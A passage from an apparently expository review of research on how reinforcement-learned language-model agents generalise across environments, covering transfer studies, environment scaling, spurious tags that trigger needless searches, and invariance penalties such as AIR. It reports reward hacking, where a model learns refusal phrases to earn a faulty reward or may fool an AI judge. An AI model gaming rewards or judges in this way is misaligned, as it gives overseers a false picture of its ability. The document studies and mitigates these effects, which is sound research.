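| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.13 |
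| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.23 |

In unseen environments, the 7B model gained 3.44 points on average and the 3B model gained 3.32. In their own training environments, they gained about 41 and 51 points respectively. These figures are changes from the starting model, and they do not measure the generalisation gap because the five environments differ in difficulty and scoring.

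Skills transferred much more easily within an environment. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the 7B model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

The average gain in unseen environments is small, and results vary a lot around it. Scores fell in 12 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and unseen test environment. Gains on BabyAI make up more than half of the 7B model's total gain, and without BabyAI as a test environment, that model's average gain is only 1.7 points.

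One of the largest improvements was on WebShop after training on SearchQA. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search box, while the trained agent searched for the key details, which plausibly explains the improvement.

The 7B model's WebShop score fell the most, from 28.6 to 10.3, after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the other four environments do not. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on this list and could not choose valid actions without it. But the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so the list cannot be the whole explanation. Training an agent in BabyAI with the list removed would test this explanation more directly.

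### Why another study found mostly losses

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, did a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The unmodified model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there had almost no room to fall. They therefore prepared two starting points, one with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop and the other with supervised training on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld.

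From each starting point, they trained agents in one environment for 150 steps with GRPO and tested them in the others, using three random seeds. Success rates fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The average drop was about 10 percentage points from the first starting point and about 4 from the second.

Both studies include ALFWorld and WebShop, so their results for this pair can be compared. Each cell gives the score before and after training.

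| Training → test | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama after brief WebShop training | Llama after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld → WebShop | 15.3 → 21.9 | 28.6 → 34.3 | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 |
| WebShop → ALFWorld | 13.2 → 23.1 | 26.6 → 24.1 | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

Both studies can be right because they measure change from different starting points. Xi and colleagues started from general-purpose models, which had little specialised skill to lose. Training in any one environment could teach these models habits that help in every environment, such as writing actions in a valid format. The Llama model had already learned some of these habits during its preparation, so they counted towards its starting score and not as a gain. It had also just learned to use WebShop, and later training in other environments could overwrite that skill.

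The results of Liu and colleagues support this explanation. With the first starting point, training in ALFWorld or Sokoban reduced WebShop success to about 15 per cent. With the second, success fell only to 30.5 and 34.0 per cent respectively, probably because the supervised examples had established the skill more firmly. Sokoban was not among those examples, and its results show the opposite pattern. Training in ALFWorld or WebShop barely changed Sokoban success with the first starting point, but with the second it reduced success from 14.1 per cent to 9.8 and 9.0 per cent respectively.

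Overwriting a recent skill does not explain every loss, though. The first starting point had no special training in ALFWorld, yet its success there fell by 15 points after WebShop training. Qwen2.5-7B started from almost the same score and lost only 2.4 points. Xi and colleagues also found that a thoroughly learned skill could survive training in another environment. An agent fully trained in WebShop scored 86.5 there before training in TextCraft and 86.3 afterwards.

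The studies use different model families and training settings. Their scoring also differs, because Xi and colleagues' version of WebShop rewards partial success. Running one model from both kinds of starting point would show how much the starting point contributes to the disagreement.

### Which training environments do the least harm

Liu and colleagues also asked which properties of a training environment protect performance elsewhere. Agents trained in SciWorld and Sokoban lost the least performance elsewhere, and those trained in ALFWorld lost the most. Liu and colleagues point to the amount of text in each observation and the number of steps a task takes as explanations. Sokoban's observations average 3,114 characters and its episodes 44.0 steps. ALFWorld's observations are half as long, and WebShop's episodes average 33.9 steps. Realism does not explain the difference, because Sokoban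 is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld simulates a home.

Four environments are too few to establish such a rule, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Another possible explanation is that agents lose more in other environments when they gain more in the one they train on. The SciWorld agent had improved least in its own environment, by 20.2 points. When longer training raised that gain to 41.8 points, its average loss in the other three environments grew from 2.2 to 4.0 points. SciWorld and Sokoban still ranked ahead of the other two after longer training, but by a smaller margin.

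In a stronger test, Liu and colleagues changed the amount of text directly by adding details irrelevant to the goal, such as the colour of a wall, to half of the training attempts. Success in other environments improved in 11 of 15 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.8 points over all 15. For example, with the second starting point, the WebShop agent's success in ALFWorld rose from 17.0 to 25.8 per cent. The agents plausibly learned to ignore irrelevant text, much as random backgrounds can teach an agent with a camera to ignore colour. Familiarity with text from the other environments may also have helped, because one kind of addition that Liu and colleagues describe puts a WebShop page on a monitor in an ALFWorld room.

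Written reasoning had a larger effect in some cases. From the second starting point, an agent trained in ALFWorld with reasoning succeeded in 30.5 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 1.0 per cent for one trained without it. Both had learned ALFWorld well, gaining 60.6 and 51.3 points respectively. The agents trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training without reasoning from the effect of testing without it.

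### More environments or more problems

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) test whether new environments help where more problems do not. They wrote 400 small programs, each an environment that generates reasoning problems and checks the answers. One generates lists to sort, for example, and another generates Sudoku grids to complete. Each program can produce an unlimited number of problems, and the difficulty rises once the model answers 90 per cent of the hardest current ones correctly.

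Four models were each trained on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments in separate runs with otherwise identical settings, then tested on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. For all four models, test accuracy rose with the number of training environments. A shortage of problems cannot explain the weaker results with one environment, since that environment never runs out of new problems. Models trained on it saw many problems but little variety, like a cart-pole agent trained for a million steps on only two pole lengths.

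Zeng and colleagues based the comparison on a single sequence of nested sets, starting with multiplication, and a different first environment might have given a better result. Some test environments also closely resemble environments in the largest training set. For instance, the training set contains a minimum weighted spanning tree problem, and the test contains a minimum spanning tree problem. So part of the benefit of 256 environments may come from covering more of the kinds of problem in the test.

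A second experiment compared training on new environments with further training on an existing dataset. It started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained on about 136,000 problems until it stopped improving much. Training on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU hours raised the model's average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points. Training on the original problems instead for another 3,600 GPU hours raised it by 0.49 points.

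These are single-answer puzzles, but agents that use tools over many steps also benefit from more environments. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score in four test domains rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent as the number of training environments grew from 0 to 1,978. Most of the improvement came within the first 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar pattern over a much narrower range. Qwen3 models of three sizes improved steadily on multi-turn tool use with 50, 75 and 85 environments, and they gained more from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. In both studies the improvement levels off, as it did with more game levels.

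It is hard to vary the number of environments without also changing the data. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 20,000 artificial problems from four environments with 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The smaller set led to better generalisation to mathematics, which suggests that the number of problems was not the cause. But the two sets also differed in the source and type of problem, so the number of environments may not be the only reason.

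*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) also argues from theory that an agent's training objective contains no term for performance under other rules, even when the agent trains on more tasks within one environment.

One environment can nevertheless be enough if new ones share its rules. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained language models to answer questions by searching a world of invented facts, then tested them in newly generated worlds, including one ten times as large. Accuracy followed the same pattern as in the training world, and the Qwen2.5 agents again made more searches for questions that required more steps. Memorised facts would have been useless in the new worlds, so the agents must have learned how to search. The new worlds could be searched in the same way as the training world, whereas an agent that moves from BabyAI to WebShop meets a different kind of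 observation and a different set of actions.

### A tag that triggers unnecessary searches

The studies above show that performance can fall in a new environment, but they do not isolate the input responsible. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated such an input by adding a known spurious feature, as in the cart-pole experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual and 500 maths questions. The agent could search the web, which helps with the factual questions, or run Python code, which helps with the maths. The reward depended only on the final answer.

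In each run, they added one tag to every factual question and to none of the maths questions. The three tags were a made-up web-index label, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of them affects whether a question requires a search. The tag works like an environment identifier for the two groups of questions. The question itself also reveals its group, so in training an agent can choose the right tool from either the tag or the question.

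The experimenters tested the agent on the same maths questions with and without the tag, so any consistent difference in its behaviour comes from the tag. The table gives the search rates in per cent. The training questions came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school-level problems.

| Tag | DeepMath, with tag | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with tag | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
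| Web-index label | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| "Reference" | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |

The largest effect was 39.2 percentage points, for the web-index label on GSM8K. When the training questions had no tags, adding one at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points. The agents therefore learned to associate tags with searching during reinforcement learning, which lasted only 30 steps.

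A test of final answers could easily have missed the needless searching. With the web-index label on GSM8K, the agent searched needlessly on about 40 per cent of questions, but its accuracy was 83.0 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent without the label. The agent could ignore the search results and still solve the problem, so the training reward gives an agent little incentive to drop an unnecessary search. The answer-format instruction reduced accuracy more, from 93.4 per cent without it to 81.6 per cent with it.

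### Why only some tags had an effect

In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues added tags associated with programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths training questions, and tested whether these tags made the agent run Python on factual questions. The effect was barely larger than in agents trained without the tags.

The two cases differed in how much the agent had learned and in the wording of the tags. Over the 30 steps, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent, while its accuracy on maths questions stayed between about 45 and 50 per cent. To separate the effects of these differences, the experimenters swapped the tags, putting the programming tags on factual questions and the search tags on maths questions. The table shows how much each kind of tag increased the use of the wrong tool, in percentage points.

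| Type of tag | On factual questions in training: extra searches on maths | On maths questions in training: extra Python use on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests searching | 7.7 to 39.2 | at most 2.2 |
| Suggests programming | at most 3.5 | at most 5.2 |

Most of the 5.2 in the last cell does not come from training with the tag, since the same tag raised Python use by 4.1 points in an agent trained without it.

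A strong shortcut thus appeared only when the agent had learned to use the tool and the tag's wording suggested that tool. Yang and colleagues infer that agents may become more prone to shortcuts as they become more capable. A simple explanation is that when searching leads to more correct answers, GRPO reinforces searching in response to whatever is in the prompt, including the tag. If running Python does not improve the results, training has little to reinforce.

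The evidence for this is still thin. The well-learned tool was always web search and the poorly learned one was always Python, so some other difference between the tools could matter. Each condition also had only one training run. A better test would be to train the agent until it had also learned to solve the maths questions with Python, and then check whether the programming tags began to have an effect.

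The tag's effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. With the answer-format instruction, Yang and colleagues varied the share of tagged training questions that were factual. At 100 per cent, the tag added 21.7 points to the search rate on DeepMath. At 90 and 80 per cent it added about 12, and at 70 per cent it added nothing. Each level was run only once, so exactly where the effect disappears is uncertain. At 50 per cent, where the tag says nothing about the type of question, the effect was 2.1 points. Someone who knows about a misleading tag could therefore remove most of its influence by adding it equally often to both kinds of question.

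### Rewarding the choice of tool

Yang and colleagues' own remedy does not require knowing the tag. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question. The reward becomes

1 for a correct answer (0 otherwise) − 0.5 × the number of unnecessary tool calls.

A correct answer now earns 0.5 instead of 1 if the agent made one needless search. In agents trained with this reward, the tags raised the search rate on maths questions by at most 0.3 points. Accuracy on GSM8K questions rose to about 92 per cent with each of the three tags.

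The agent never saw a tagged maths question in training, so the penalty could not correct the mistake directly. The penalty may have corrected it indirectly, through the factual questions. If the judge marked a search as unnecessary for some of them, the tag no longer reliably indicated that searching would be rewarded, and the agent had to use the question itself to decide.

However, Yang and colleagues report the effect of this reward only on maths questions, where the agent should never search. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would produce the same search rates. Results for factual questions would show whether it had learned when a search is useful. The method also relies on the judge to decide what is necessary, which is easier for a school maths problem than for a long research task.

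### What pretraining changes

Pretraining gives an agent some ability in environments where it has never trained. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 27 and 67 in Xi and colleagues' five environments before any reinforcement learning. Because of this ability, the agent has less to learn from the training environments and can carry a skill, such as writing a good search query, from one environment to another.

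Pretraining also gives words a meaning before reinforcement learning begins. In cart-pole, the extra inputs had no prior meaning for the network, so any input with the right statistics could become a shortcut. For the language model, a Python header on factual questions was statistically as good a cue as a web-index label but had far less effect. Pretraining probably made the association between "web index" and searching easier to learn. If so, it offers some protection against arbitrary cues but makes plausible ones more dangerous.

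Pretraining does not change what the reward measures, so a policy that follows the tag can still earn as much in training as one that considers the question. Many training methods add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, but Yang and colleagues had switched it off. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a study of models that answer questions from retrieved passages, explains why this penalty does not remove a shortcut that raises the reward. The best policy under the penalty satisfies

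π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to the output y, R(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.04, a common default, an output that earns 0.1 more than another has its relative odds multiplied by about 12. With β = 0.4 the factor is only about 1.3, but a legitimate improvement worth 0.1 shrinks by the same amount.

Another weakness of the penalty in the tag experiment is that it applies only to training prompts, none of which is a maths question with a tag. It therefore does not directly limit how the agent responds to such questions.

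### Invariance penalties for language models

An invariance penalty would not necessarily remove the tag's influence either. If the factual questions form one environment and the maths questions another, the rule "search if the tag is present, otherwise run Python" chooses the right tool in both, so it can satisfy IRM's constraint. The variance penalty in REx would not penalise this rule more than one based on the question itself, because both choose the same tools and have the same losses. These methods would need training environments in which the tag is reliable to different degrees, as colour was in the coloured-digit experiment.

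Such penalties are rare in language-model training. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) notes that researchers designed IRM and its relatives mainly for classification and had not adapted them to text generation with LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of added weights. The paper's method makes the gradients from different versions of a problem agree, but it trains a model to imitate another model's reasoning and does not use reinforcement learning. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses IRM only to interpret why training on incorrect reasoning can improve generalisation.

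Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, added the V-REx penalty to GRPO. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B on safety, moral reasoning and maths, and treated different ways of presenting the same task as different environments. Some environments used multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, which a program can mark reliably. Others used open-ended requests, including disguised harmful ones, and another language model had to judge the answers.

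The penalty usually made the results worse. V-REx can equalise losses by raising the lower one, and here the versions with the most reliable marking usually have the lower loss. The model then gets worse at the multiple-choice questions without necessarily getting better at the open-ended ones.

Wang and colleagues therefore changed the penalty so that it acts in only one direction. Their method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), adds

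Σ (R_c − R_anchor)²

over the open-ended versions c. R_c is the loss on version c, and R_anchor is the loss on the reliably marked versions, which the penalty treats as a constant. If the losses are 0.5 and 0.1, V-REx pushes both towards the middle, while AIR pushes only the 0.5 towards 0.1. If an open-ended version has a suspiciously low loss, AIR pushes it up, because the model may have found a way to fool the judge.

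The table gives the percentage of tasks for which the model answered every version correctly. These versions came from a different procedure than the versions used in training.

| Subject | GRPO | GRPO with V-REx | GRPO with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 13.7 | 8.8 | 60.8 |
| Moral reasoning | 14.7 | 3.7 | 47.8 |
| Maths | 40.7 | 42.5 | 61.1 |

V-REx did little harm in maths, where a program can mark most versions and the losses are about equally reliable. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation of why V-REx failed in the other two subjects.

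They also tested AIR with a deliberately bad reward, which gave full marks to any open-ended answer containing a refusal phrase such as "I am sorry". The model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to produce these phrases, but a stricter judge found that its answers had not become safer. The model trained with AIR also earned the easy reward, but the stricter judge rated its answers much higher.

AIR needs at least one trustworthy version of every task, which is easier to provide for a multiple-choice question than for a long shopping or research task. Wang and colleagues varied how single prompts were presented and did not test whether AIR helps an agent that acts over many steps in environments with different rules.
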